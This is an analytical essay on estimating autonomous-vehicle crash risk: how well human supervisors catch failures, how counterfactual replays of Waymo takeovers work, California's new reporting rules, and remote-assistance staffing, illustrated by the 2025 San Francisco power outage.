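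Monitoring systems differ in quality, so an assessor can't give every fleet with a cabin camera the same credit. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* describes how engineers covered the camera lens, obscured the driver's face, looked down and put a phone-sized foam block in the driver's hands to see how each car responded. No system did well in every category, but in each category at least one did. These tests show whether a car detects inattention, but not how many crashes the resulting alerts prevent.

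### A hundredfold improvement with the same crash rate

In an earlier example, relaxed drivers cancelled out a halving of the machine-alone crash rate. If supervisors miss more when failures are rare, they could cancel out a much larger improvement. Suppose a machine would crash once per 1,000 miles by itself, and its supervisors prevent 99.9% of those crashes. In a million miles, they prevent 999 of 1,000 crashes, and one happens. Suppose the machine then improves until it would crash only once per 100,000 miles by itself, but its supervisors relax and prevent only 90% of those crashes. In a million miles, they now prevent 9 of 10 crashes, so one still happens.

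The table adds two more invented stages, one between those two and one after them:

| Miles per rescue needed | Rescues needed per million miles | Share prevented | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 99.9% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 98% | 2 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 90% | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0% | 1 |

The crash rate with a supervisor is the same in the first and third rows, although the self-driving system is a hundred times better in the third. In the second row, the system is ten times better than in the first, but the crash rate is twice as high. By the last row, the supervisor prevents no crashes, and the system matches the original crash rate alone.

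Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year has to take over from the first machine ten times a year, which gives them plenty of practice and regularly reminds them not to trust it. With the third machine, they have to take over only once in ten years.

Whether this happens in practice depends on how much the share of rescues that drivers miss grows as the machine improves. In the example, it grows a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 10%, which cancels the improvement in the machine. If it grew only tenfold, to 1%, the supervised rate would fall from 1 crash per million miles to 0.1. Research on complacency supports the idea that the share grows, but doesn't establish by how much for drivers on real roads.

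### Owners, test drivers, crews and monitors

Owners receive little or no training, and nobody limits their hours or checks that they are sober. But they can choose not to use the system on a difficult road, and most have a strong incentive not to crash their own car.

Employers can train and monitor test drivers, but the job may involve repeating the same route for hours, and rules help only if someone enforces them. Uber used cabin video to identify 18 test drivers who had broken its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. The true number could have been much higher, because supervisors rarely checked the video and mostly did so after suspecting a violation.

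Uber originally put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that Uber cut the crew to one about five months before the Tempe crash, while its rival Cruise used two. In the NTSB's view, the second person gave the crew another chance to spot a hazard and reminded the driver to pay attention.

A second person helps less than simple multiplication suggests. If each person alone would miss 10% of the necessary rescues, and their failures were independent, both would miss only 1%. But if half of each person's misses involve hazards that appear too late for anybody, the pair would miss 5.3%, because the second person can help only with the other half. The pair would miss even more if the second person had to shout a warning and wait for the driver to act.

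Monitors in the passenger seat, like those in Tesla's Austin robotaxis, are the hardest to assess. If a monitor can stop the car but can't steer it, even a perfectly attentive monitor can't prevent some crashes. Stopping would have been the right response in Tempe, but it may not help if the car has drifted into the path of an oncoming truck. If avoiding 10% of the would-be crashes requires steering, the prevention probability can't exceed 90%. Response times from people with a wheel and pedals therefore can't be applied to these monitors.

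### Evidence that supervision can work

Supervisors can still be useful. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, with software that couldn't anticipate a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. Its test drivers said they met such pedestrians routinely, so they probably prevented some crashes. In Wang and Zhou's review of 749 safety-critical takeovers, 97 involved a vehicle ahead that was visible on video but missing, late or wrong in the recorded data. The cause of these data errors is uncertain, but the human took over in each case.

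Tesla's European tests are also encouraging. If the software alone would have had 23 crashes there, as calculated earlier, the trained drivers prevented all of them. But at 95% confidence, 23 successes out of 23 are still compatible with a prevention probability as low as 88%. These drivers also had frequent practice, because they had to intervene in about 1% of encounters, so they were in the position of someone supervising the first machine in the example rather than the third.

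Good design may help keep people attentive. IIHS researcher Alexandra Mueller, who led the Tesla study, called escalating alerts "very effective in getting drivers to change their behavior", but she wanted safeguards to ensure that the change was towards attentive driving. After Tempe, Uber went back to two-person crews, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. The NTSB welcomed these changes but didn't measure their effect on the prevention probability.

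Another approach is to let drivers make small steering corrections without switching the system off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that owners whose cars allowed this were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. The survey covered 1,260 owners, according to Autobody News' *Cooperative Steering Enhances Driver Safety in Partial Automation*. These are self-reports, and drivers with their hands on the wheel may still not be watching the road. People also have to leave driver monitoring switched on. Claims Journal (2025) reported that nearly nine in ten Subaru owners with a driver-monitoring camera told IIHS they used it most or all of the time.

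### What a fleet would have to measure

To estimate its own prevention probability, a company first needs to count the times the car made a dangerous mistake and the supervisor did nothing. Takeover logs omit these cases, and crash reports include only those that ended in a crash. Reviewers could look for them in a random sample of all driving, including uneventful miles. A sample of cabin video would have revealed glances like the 26.5-second one in Tempe long before one appeared in a crash report.

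For each hazard, the company should record when it became visible, when the supervisor looked at it, when they first acted and how much time was left. It should keep these times separate by condition.

Researchers can use a test track to stage failures that are too rare to study on the road. If supervisors prevented a crash in all 30 staged failures, the 3/*n* rule would give 95% confidence that they prevent at least 90% of such crashes. Showing 99% would take 300 staged failures without a crash, and 99.9% would take 3,000. Each driver can be surprised only once or twice, so the higher figures would require many drivers. People on a test track are also likely to be more alert than an owner on the way home from work.

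The hundredfold example depends on supervisors getting worse as rescues become rarer. A company could test this by comparing drivers who have recently had to intervene with drivers who haven't done so for months, using the same software on similar roads. It could also randomly assign drivers stricter or looser alerts. If drivers miss the same share of hazards after months without a rescue, the example is too pessimistic for that fleet.

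## Estimating the machine-alone crash rate from supervised driving

To estimate how often its system would crash alone, a company can go through the occasions on which a supervisor took over, estimate how many would otherwise have ended in a crash, and add those to the crashes that happened. It doesn't need to know how reliable its supervisors are in general.

Suppose a fleet drives 1 million supervised miles with 400 takeovers and 2 crashes, neither caused by a supervisor. The machine alone would have had 2 crashes if no takeover prevented a crash, and 402 if every takeover prevented one, so its crash rate is between 2 and 402 per million miles. The crash record by itself sets no maximum, so counting takeovers helps, but the range is still much too wide for the company to base a decision on.

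The maximum of 402 also holds only if the log is complete, and it applies only to the miles the system drove, not to any difficult miles that supervisors chose to drive by hand.

### Recording and sorting the takeovers

The car should save its sensor data, software version and control movements from well before each takeover until well after it. Reviewers can then sort the takeovers by cause.

| Type | Example | What the assessor should do |
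|---|---|---|
| Necessary | The supervisor brakes for a pedestrian after the car has failed to slow down. | Replay all of them. |
| Precautionary | The supervisor takes over because children are playing near the road. | Replay all of them, since the car might have coped. |
| Operational | The supervisor's shift ends. | Replay a random sample, in case reviewers have mislabelled some. |
| System-initiated | The car detects a faulty sensor and asks the supervisor to drive. | Replay what a driverless car would do instead, such as stopping at the roadside. |

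*Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2021) describes another type of disengagement, the planned disengagement, in which a company introduces a fault to test the response. Planned disengagements don't belong in the estimate, because the fault wouldn't have occurred in ordinary driving.

### Why disengagement rates mislead

California began collecting companies' disengagement reports in 2014, and several researchers studied the trend in disengagements as a sign of progress. In the early data, under 1% of disengagements led to a crash. Song and colleagues cite one analysis that found 0.8% for 2014 to 2016 and another that found one crash for every 178 disengagements between 2014 and 2017.

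The figures count crashes that happened despite a takeover. The other takeovers, more than 99% of the total, include any that prevented a crash as well as those at the end of a shift, so we can't conclude that they were all unnecessary.

An estimate can also count too many takeovers as prevented crashes. Song and colleagues examined 168 crashes and found a disengagement in 24% of them. In 68% of those, the collision was the next event after the disengagement. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* cites this as evidence that 68% of disengagements prevented an imminent collision. But the sample included only crashes, so it can't show how often a takeover prevents one. Applying the 68% figure to the 400 takeovers in the example would wrongly add 272 crashes to the estimate.

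Zhao and colleagues argue that a disengagement rate is not a safety indicator. Some takeovers are false alarms, as when the driver doesn't trust the car in an unfamiliar traffic pattern or finds the ride uncomfortable. The rate also leaves out dangers that neither the driver nor the car notices, where only luck prevents a crash. It depends on the driver's alertness and trust in the car, both of which change as the software improves. A company under pressure to report fewer disengagements could tell its drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would lower the rate but make testing more dangerous.

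A falling disengagement rate can also mislead. In earlier work, Zhao and colleagues fitted statistical models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement data. They found the models useful for predicting future disengagements but advise against using such forecasts to decide whether a car is safe. Even if most updates are improvements, the latest one may be worse. The forecast won't reflect this until failures occur, so it is least reliable for the release that the company wants to approve.

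Unnoticed dangers are less of a problem for estimating the machine-alone crash rate. If the supervisor did nothing, the machine's own driving determined the outcome and any crash is already in the count, so only the takeovers need a replay.

### What California requires now

California has dropped disengagement reports. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for testing, announced the adoption of new rules on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV accepts the industry's argument that many disengagements happen for routine or discretionary reasons and have little to do with safety.

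Companies testing with a driver must now report each month the system failures that led the driver to take over, with the time, place and cause. For driverless tests, they must report cars that become immobilised. They must also report collisions, hard braking in autonomous mode and autonomous miles, separately for supervised and driverless testing. Most of these duties start 120 days after the rules take effect. If the rules took effect on the day they were adopted, these duties began on 26 August 2026, so the new data cover a short period.

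California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines a system failure as a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. The definition includes degraded performance. A broken sensor clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a company must report a takeover when every component works and the software wrongly predicts what a pedestrian will do. Purely precautionary takeovers don't count as system failures.

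The new reports should contain fewer irrelevant events, but outsiders will no longer see the total number of takeovers. In the example, the company might report only 20 system failures, and outsiders couldn't calculate the maximum of 402. The old reporting requirement was too vague for companies to apply uniformly, but the total still gave a rough maximum. The new rules also cover only systems at Levels 3 to 5, so they don't require such reports for driver assistance.

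### How to replay a takeover

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) describes how Waymo estimated what its cars would have done without a takeover. Waymo used counterfactual simulation, a computer replay with the human intervention left out.

The replay begins with the car's position, direction, speed and acceleration just before the takeover. Waymo gives the recorded sensor data to the software version that was driving at the time and simulates the car's path over the next few seconds. Using a newer version would be misleading, because engineers had used what they learned from these takeovers to improve it.

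Waymo then checks whether the simulated car would have overlapped with the recorded position of any other road user. An overlap doesn't necessarily mean a crash. In one of Schwall and colleagues' examples, the car slows for a pedestrian near a crosswalk. The supervisor can see that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, so they take over and return to the original speed, and the driver behind never has to brake. In the simulation, the car keeps slowing while the vehicle behind follows its recorded path and runs into it. A real driver would probably have braked.

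When the paths overlap, Waymo therefore replaces the other road user's recorded path with a simulated response. The models that simulate these responses account for reaction time and limits on how hard a person can brake or swerve. Waymo calibrated them with data on real crashes and near-crashes, and uses different models for different road users, such as truck drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. If the paths still meet, Waymo estimates the severity of the crash from what the car hits, how fast and at what angle.

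The check for overlaps can also miss crashes. Suppose the supervisor takes over and speeds up, so a driver waiting in a side street stays there. Without the takeover, the car would have been further away, and the other driver might have pulled out in front of it. The replay doesn't simulate the other driver's decision, so it leaves the waiting vehicle in its recorded position and finds no overlap with the simulated car.

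### What Waymo found in 2020

The study is now dated as evidence about the software, but it is still a useful example of the method. Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators in the driver's seat, and 65,000 miles without a driver between January 2019 and September 2020. Schwall and colleagues counted every contact, however slight, including a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. They reported 47 contacts, 18 actual and 29 simulated. Two of the 29 also involved a real contact, but the contact was worse when replayed without the operator.

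One of the actual contacts happened in driverless mode, so the supervised cars had 19, or 3.1 per million miles. Adding the 27 that happened only in simulation gives 46 contacts for the machine alone, or 7.5 per million miles. If the replays are right and the operators caused none of the contacts, the operators prevented 59% of the contacts the machine would have had.

That share is low partly because supervisors can do little about certain crashes. In supervised driving, 13 of the 15 rear-end collisions actually happened, and in most of them another driver hit Waymo's car from behind. Of the 15 collisions between crossing or turning vehicles, 14 happened only in simulation. The operators were evidently much better at avoiding a vehicle that cut across their path than one approaching from behind.

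None of the 47 contacts was severe enough to make a life-threatening injury likely. In seven of those from supervised driving, an airbag deployed or would have deployed in at least one vehicle. Two of the seven happened and five were simulated, so the rate of these crashes was 0.33 per million miles with an operator and 1.15 for the machine alone. The counts are too small to give a precise ratio between the two rates.

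The replays greatly narrowed the possible range. More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no simulated contact, which means there were at least 27,000 disengagements. Without the replays, Waymo could have concluded only that the machine-alone rate was between 3.1 contacts per million miles and an upper limit of at least 4,400.

The estimate depends heavily on whether the takeovers judged harmless in replay really were harmless. If just one in 1,000 of them would have ended in contact, there would be at least 27 more contacts, roughly doubling the number found in the replays.

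### What the replays can't settle

Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that replays can be wrong in both directions. A driver who crashes in the replay might really have swerved in time, and one who brakes in the replay might really have been looking at a phone. Waymo's models gave a single response to each situation, and the researchers suggest that it would be better to model a range of responses, each with a probability.

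One simulated crash involved a driver coming the wrong way down the road at night. In the simulation, Waymo's car stopped in its lane and the other vehicle hit it at 29 mph. The researchers assumed that the other driver was badly impaired or tired and wouldn't have reacted. If that driver had steered away, the vehicles might not have collided.

The study leaves out any second collision after the first impact. In police-reported crashes on similar roads, a second impact is rarely worse than the first, so this probably makes little difference to the count. A bigger limitation is that 6.1 million miles is too short to estimate the rate of severe crashes. The researchers also warn against comparing their count with police records, which omit most of the very minor contacts that the study included. Waymo's cars stayed on roads with speed limits of up to 45 mph and didn't operate without a driver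 in heavy rain or dust storms, so the result can't be applied to faster roads or to driverless operation in that weather.

The best way to validate a replay would be to predict the contact rate for a particular software release, then run that release on the same streets without a supervisor. The study contains only a very small comparison of this kind. At 7.5 contacts per million miles, Waymo's driverless cars would be expected to have about 0.5 contacts in 65,000 miles, and they had one. That result is consistent with the prediction, but also with a rate several times higher or lower.

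In the IIHS study's data, before filtering by severity, Waymo's driverless cars had 7.4 crashes per million miles between 2021 and 2024, almost exactly the rate in the 2020 study. The close match could be a coincidence, because the later miles came from four cities, with newer software and a different reporting rule.

A company could test individual replays more directly by staging failures on a test track with soft targets. In some runs a driver would take over, and in others the car would continue on its own. The company could then check whether replays of the takeovers predict what happens when no one takes over. This would test predictions of the car's path better than predictions of how other people respond, since a soft target doesn't react like a frightened driver.

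### From replays to a rate

In the example of 2 crashes and 400 takeovers, suppose the replays find that 30 takeovers would have ended in contact. If all 30 are certain, the machine-alone rate is 32 per million miles. If each had only an even chance of ending in contact, the expected number is 15 and the rate is 17. In general, the estimate is

*m* = (*c* + *q*₁ + *q*₂ + … + *q*ₖ) / *n*

where *c* is the number of actual crashes that the human didn't cause, each *q* is the probability that a takeover prevented a crash, *k* is the number of takeovers and *n* is the distance in millions of miles. The actual and simulated crashes must meet the same definition.

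The assessor should also replay takeovers that are followed by a crash. If the machine alone would probably have avoided the crash, the assessor should attribute it to the human and not count it towards *c*.

An approximate 95% margin for chance is

2 × √(*c* + *q*₁² + *q*₂² + … + *q*ₖ²) / *n*

With 30 even chances, this is 2 × √(2 + 30 × 0.25), or about 6, so the rate is roughly 11 to 23 crashes per million miles.

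That range assumes that the even chances are correct. An error in the model of human responses could affect all 30 replays in the same way, and more takeovers wouldn't average it out. The estimate falls to 9.5 if the true probability is 25% in every case, and rises to 24.5 if it is 75%. Allowing for chance as well gives a range of about 6 to 33. An assessor should rerun the replays with slower and faster reactions by other drivers, and report how much the estimate changes.

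If each of the other 370 takeovers had even a 1% chance of preventing a crash, the estimate would rise by 3.7 crashes, from 17 to 20.7.

Severity requires a similar calculation. Suppose 6 of the 30 possible contacts would have been fast enough to have a 20% chance of injuring somebody. If each had a 50% chance of happening, together they add 6 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.6 injury crashes per million miles.

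The replays give an estimate of 17 crashes for the machine alone, and 2 were recorded, which implies that the supervisors prevented about 88% of the crashes. Because this share is calculated from the replays, it isn't independent evidence that they are accurate. An assessor should compare it with results from staged failures and cabin video. If those results suggest that supervisors prevent only half of crashes, then either the replay estimate is too high or the supervisors do better on the road than in the tests.

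### Comparing supervised and driverless cars directly

A company could avoid most of these assumptions by running the same software on the same streets with and without supervisors. It could assign cars at random each day, so that both groups drove in similar traffic and weather. The difference between the two crash rates would be the supervisors' effect, including any crashes they caused.

Comparing crash rates with and without supervisors takes a lot of driving if crashes are rare. Suppose the machine alone has 4 crashes per million miles and supervisors prevent half of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% confidence level, the company would need about 12 million miles with supervisors and 12 million without. The unsupervised driving would also expose the public to the very risk being measured, so the company has to use replays first.

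Existing records rarely allow such a clean comparison. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* compared supervised and driverless fleets on San Francisco streets, excluding freeways.

| Fleet | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several companies, supervised | 9,206,603 | 145 | 15.7 |
| Waymo, driverless pilot | 994,842 | 14 | 14.1 |
| Cruise, driverless pilot | 461,045 | 27 | 58.6 |
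| Cruise, driverless paid service | 266,021 | 17 | 63.9 |

Comparing supervised and driverless crash rates doesn't isolate the effect of removing the supervisor, because much else changed too. The driverless fleets combined had 33.7 crashes per million miles, about twice the supervised rate, but Waymo's figures alone show hardly any difference.

The supervised figure combines data from Waymo, Cruise, Lyft and Zoox, whose systems were at different stages of development. It covers December 2019 to November 2022, while the driverless miles were driven from March 2022 to August 2023. The driverless cars did more of their driving at night, when there was less traffic. Companies had to report every driverless crash to NHTSA, however slight, but the supervised count came from state reports of crashes that caused damage or injury.

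The crash rate may depend more on the company than on whether there is a supervisor. In California between 2015 and 2019, according to Song and colleagues, Waymo had 15 crashes per million miles of automated testing and Cruise had 67. Most of those miles were supervised, yet these rates are close to the two companies' later driverless rates in San Francisco. The supervisors may still have prevented crashes. The software improved in the meantime, which could have made up for their removal, and Waymo had done much of its earlier testing on the quieter streets around Mountain View. But averaging over several companies can make differences between them look like an effect of supervision.

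### Running the software while a human drives

A company can also run its software passively. The software receives live sensor data and computes how it would steer and brake, but a human does all the driving. The software's driving errors therefore can't cause a crash, and the company can test it over many miles, including in conditions where nobody would yet trust it to drive.

Passive running works well for testing the software's perception. If the software fails to detect a cyclist who is plainly visible in the recording, that is a mistake regardless of who was driving. Passive running can also reveal where the software would have driven differently from the human, such as by continuing when the human braked. Engineers can then replay the most worrying cases.

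In passive running, the human drives and the car doesn't carry out the software's decisions, so their consequences can't be observed. Suppose the software would steer one degree off course at 45 mph. If it were driving, the car would drift about a metre sideways in three seconds, and then it might correct itself or hit something. But because the human keeps the car in the middle of the lane, the software makes each new decision from a safe position that its own driving might not have reached. The log may therefore contain only a series of small disagreements between the software and the driver.

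The recording also lacks other people's reactions to what the software would have done. If the software would have braked but the human didn't, the driver behind had no reason to slow down, so the recording can't show whether that driver would have stopped in time. The same problem arises in Waymo's example of the pedestrian near the crosswalk.

A count of disagreements is no better an estimate of the crash rate than a count of disengagements. The software may disagree with the human because it is more cautious, because it has chosen an equally safe route, or because it has failed to detect a truck. To estimate crashes, the company has to simulate what would have happened if the software had been driving. The simulation has to cover a longer period than one run after a takeover, because the software might have put the car in a different position long before the disagreement.

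## Remote assistance and its limits when many cars need help at once

Driverless cars can depend on remote staff, who respond to requests for guidance and help when a car is stuck. A driverless crash record therefore reflects both the software and the help available at the time. The record includes any crashes the staff caused and leaves out those they helped to avoid. An assessor doesn't need to correct for the staff's effect as long as the help stays equally good, but it may get worse in an emergency.

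### What remote staff do

In the simplest form of help, a person answers a question from the car, for example by confirming that it can go at an intersection where the traffic lights have failed. Remote staff can also suggest a path, such as a way around a closed road. In both cases, the ADS still drives and can reject the advice, whereas a remote driver takes over the steering and braking.

These forms of help make "driverless" miles depend on people to different degrees. An assessor should count miles that a person drives remotely separately, because they are not automated. After a person suggests a path or gives a confirmation, the car drives itself, but without that help it would have had to wait or rely on an uncertain judgement. The record doesn't show how safe that judgement would have been.

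### What the companies have disclosed

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for its 3,000 cars, which drove over 4 million miles a week, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about one agent for every 43 cars. According to the website Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required about one agent for every three cars but have since loosened the rule.

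Waymo's ratio of remote agents to cars rules out continuous remote driving but not frequent help, though Human Progress argues that it shows the cars handle the vast majority of situations alone. If each request takes a minute, 70 agents can answer up to 4,200 an hour, or about 706,000 a week. The cars could therefore be requesting help as often as once every 5.7 miles. The true rate is probably lower, since agents are unlikely to be busy all the time, but Waymo hasn't published it.

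Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their cars need help from remote staff, and all seven refused to say, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by his office. They were more open about where their staff work, and most disclosed how long a signal takes to travel between the car and the staff.

| Company | Where remote staff work | One-way signal delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 milliseconds in the US, 250 from abroad |
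| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Undisclosed |
| Aurora | Texas and Pittsburgh | Undisclosed |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 milliseconds, 500 at worst |
| Zoox | United States | 333 milliseconds at worst |
| Nuro | United States | 200 milliseconds |
| Motional | United States | 300 milliseconds to the staff, 80 back to the car |

These delays don't include the time a car spends waiting for a free agent. At 30 mph, a car travels about 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds, so a delay of that length matters much more when someone is driving the car remotely than when an agent is answering a yes-or-no question about a stationary car. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but notes that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance.

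In 2023, Cruise's cars in San Francisco triggered a remote intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles on average, and staff answered 98% of requests within three seconds, according to news reports cited in *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Hickert, Yan and Wu, 2024). These older figures can't replace the missing ones for today's fleets.

### Crashes while a Tesla employee was driving remotely

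Tesla is the company that most clearly allows remote driving. Its operators can drive a car at up to 10 mph after every other option has failed, according to a letter quoted in Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*. Tesla withheld the number of these takeovers, calling it a trade secret. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Waymo says its agents don't drive its cars, although its US-based Event Response Team can move a stopped one.

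Motorhead found the five crashes mentioned earlier, in which a remote operator was driving a Tesla robotaxi, by reading the written descriptions in NHTSA's crash data. They make up 12% of the 43 robotaxi crashes Tesla had reported through September 2026. Three of the five happened after 22 January, when Tesla began running cars without monitors. In two of the reports, Tesla didn't mark a remote operator in the driver field, so a search of that field alone would miss those crashes. Motorhead found no crash with a remote driver in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox.

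The count is one critical newsletter's interpretation, and someone else should repeat it from the federal file. If it is right, remote driving has contributed to crashes, but we can't work out its risk per mile without knowing how far operators drove. Suppose they drove one in every 1,000 of Tesla's nearly 2 million driverless miles. If all three of the later crashes happened in those 2,000 miles, the rate would be about 1,500 crashes per million miles. If operators drove ten times as far, it would be about 150. Operators also take control when the software is stuck, often in an awkward spot, so their miles are harder than average.

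Futurism also cites an Electrek report that, in January, Tesla appeared to have people watching robotaxis from a car that followed them. If those people could intervene, the miles count as supervised even though nobody was in the robotaxi's front seats.

### How many operators a fleet needs

The average number of busy operators is

cars × requests per car per hour × hours per request

If each of 1,000 cars requests help once every two hours and each request takes an operator one minute, the requests keep an average of 1,000 × 0.5 × 1/60, or 8.3, operators busy. If an outage raises the rate to ten requests per car per hour, the average rises to 1,000 × 10 × 1/60, or 167.

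A company needs more than the average, because requests sometimes bunch together by chance. Hickert and colleagues use a standard formula for the share of requests that arrive when everyone is busy:

(*a*ᵏ / *k*!) ÷ (1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*ᵏ/*k*!)

Here *a* is the average number of operators needed and *k* is the number on duty. If *a* is 8.3, 19% of requests would not get an immediate answer with nine operators on duty, compared with 1.2% with 15 and about one in 3,900 with 20. Twenty operators therefore seem more than enough for an ordinary day.

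The formula assumes that requests are independent, so that one car's request doesn't make another's more likely. This is reasonable if one car meets a badly parked van and another, across town, meets a fallen branch. But in a power cut, flood or earthquake, hundreds of cars meet the same problem at once, and there are fewer remote assistants available for each request. The cars have also driven few miles in such conditions, so the software is more likely to be unsure.

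Suppose that during the outage each car needs help after every six minutes of driving. The 20 operators can answer 1,200 requests an hour, so each of the 1,000 cars gets one answer every 50 minutes. In those 50 minutes it drives for six, spends one with an operator and waits for 43. At any moment, about 120 cars are driving, 20 are getting help and 860 are waiting.

### The San Francisco power outage

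On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

The cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers are supposed to. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sent a remote agent a request to confirm that it could go, then waited for a reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early deployment. The checks had worked in smaller outages, but the company had not yet adapted them to the size of its fleet.

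Some signals failed as early as noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., requests for help began to far exceed their usual volume, and agents took longer to answer. Waymo's account doesn't explain the timing. The sun was setting around then, and an unlit intersection at night may be harder for the cars than darkness or a failed signal alone.

Cars waiting at intersections added to the congestion, which gave other cars more reasons to stop. Waymo had begun returning some cars to the depot at about 3 p.m. because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5.55 p.m., it suspended the service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back.

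The fleet had 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car couldn't proceed without outside help. There were only 829 cars, so some must have stopped more than once, although several accounts reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo says that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, and that it can't always tell whether a car needed the help. Even if every stop had been at a dark signal, there would have been only about one stop for every four or five dark signals the cars crossed.

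Waymo's cars still seriously disrupted emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. People had to retrieve about 60 cars by hand, and first responders moved two of them.

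Waymo hasn't published how often its cars ask for help, so the rate used here is invented. If the 829 cars had all been on the road at once, and each had asked for a minute of help ten times an hour, they would have needed 138 agents. That is about twice the number Waymo had on duty worldwide two months later, and those agents also had to serve every other city.

Koopman described the outage to Fortune (2025) as an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. The distinction helps identify what needs fixing, but a risk estimate for the service has to include both kinds of failure. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. He also noticed robotaxis blocking one another, so answering requests in the order they arrived might clear a car to move while another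 still blocked its way.

Waymo has since given its cars information about regional outages, so that they ask for fewer confirmations. A sudden rise in requests about failed signals now triggers an alert, and staff can mark an area as blacked out. Waymo also told city supervisors that it had improved staffing for major incidents, but it couldn't say how many people it had added, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). It also wouldn't say how long its cars had obstructed traffic. Since July 2026, state law has required companies to let first responders who call the hotline reach a human within 30 seconds, but that rule doesn't cover requests from cars.

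These changes deal mainly with failed traffic signals. A flood or an earthquake would cause different problems, and the cars might request help just as often. More staff wouldn't help if the cars also lost their connection. The San Francisco outage also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), although Waymo blames the backlog for the delays.

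*Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team* (Thubron) reports that Tesla has cited the outage as a reason to prefer its own remote staff, who all work in the United States. The evidence for this preference is weak. Using an agent in the Philippines adds about a tenth of a second to each signal's delay, but cars were waiting for minutes. Tesla's service in California also had human drivers in the cars, so the outage didn't test whether its remote staff could cope.

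### Could remote staff supervise dangerous manoeuvres?

Remote staff could in principle do more than answer questions. Hickert and colleagues simulated a service in which remote supervisors watch cars merging onto highways and take over if necessary. The simulation used traffic counts to recreate Wednesday 1 August 2018 at 1,097 merge points in three Californian counties. A merging car needed a supervisor whenever it and a vehicle already on the highway could both reach the merge point within five seconds.

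When self-driving cars made up a quarter of the traffic, Los Angeles County needed at most 32 remote supervisors at once, compared with up to 5,067 if every car had its own. When they made up three-quarters, the county needed 67 instead of 15,329, or 38 if the cars shared their plans and made room for each other.

The study makes a good case that one person can cover many cars when each needs only a few seconds of attention. But it estimates only how many supervisors are needed, not how many crashes they would prevent. It leaves out breaks and the time needed to switch between cars, and it covers only interstates on one ordinary weekday. The five-second window is also tight, because although more than 80% of average takeover times in the research the study cites were below five seconds, some were longer. The researchers reply that cars rarely accelerate as hard as the simulation allows, so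 supervisors have more time in practice.

Even on that ordinary day, the peak of 32 supervisors in Los Angeles was about four times the average of 8.1. Hickert and colleagues found that a single team for all three counties would need fewer people than three separate teams, because busy moments in one county can coincide with quiet ones in another.

Pooling operators across a larger fleet also leaves less spare capacity per car for an emergency that affects every car. In the earlier example, 1,000 cars needed 20 operators to answer all but one request in 3,900 immediately. By the same formula, a fleet of 10,000 cars needs only 114, not 200. If every car then requests help ten times an hour, the small fleet has 12% of the operators it needs and the large one has 7%. The large fleet is therefore less prepared for an emergency, unless the emergency is confined to one of its cities.

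### Late answers and wrong answers

When a remote assistant answers late, the car is usually just stranded. This can do serious harm without a collision, as it did in the case of the ambulance in San Francisco. Because such harm hardly changes the crash rate, an assessor should estimate it separately, for example as minutes of blocked road per million miles. Waymo's 1,593 stops add up to at least 53 hours of stationary cars, though not all of them blocked anyone. Late answers can also cause some crashes, because other drivers may hit a car that has stopped where they don't expect it.

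The harm from a delay depends on what the car does while it waits. According to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), one of Aurora's driverless trucks would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answered its request for help. Waymo's cars waited at the intersection. Smith writes that a system arguably belongs at Level 3, not Level 4, if it pauses in a live lane in a way a human driver wouldn't.

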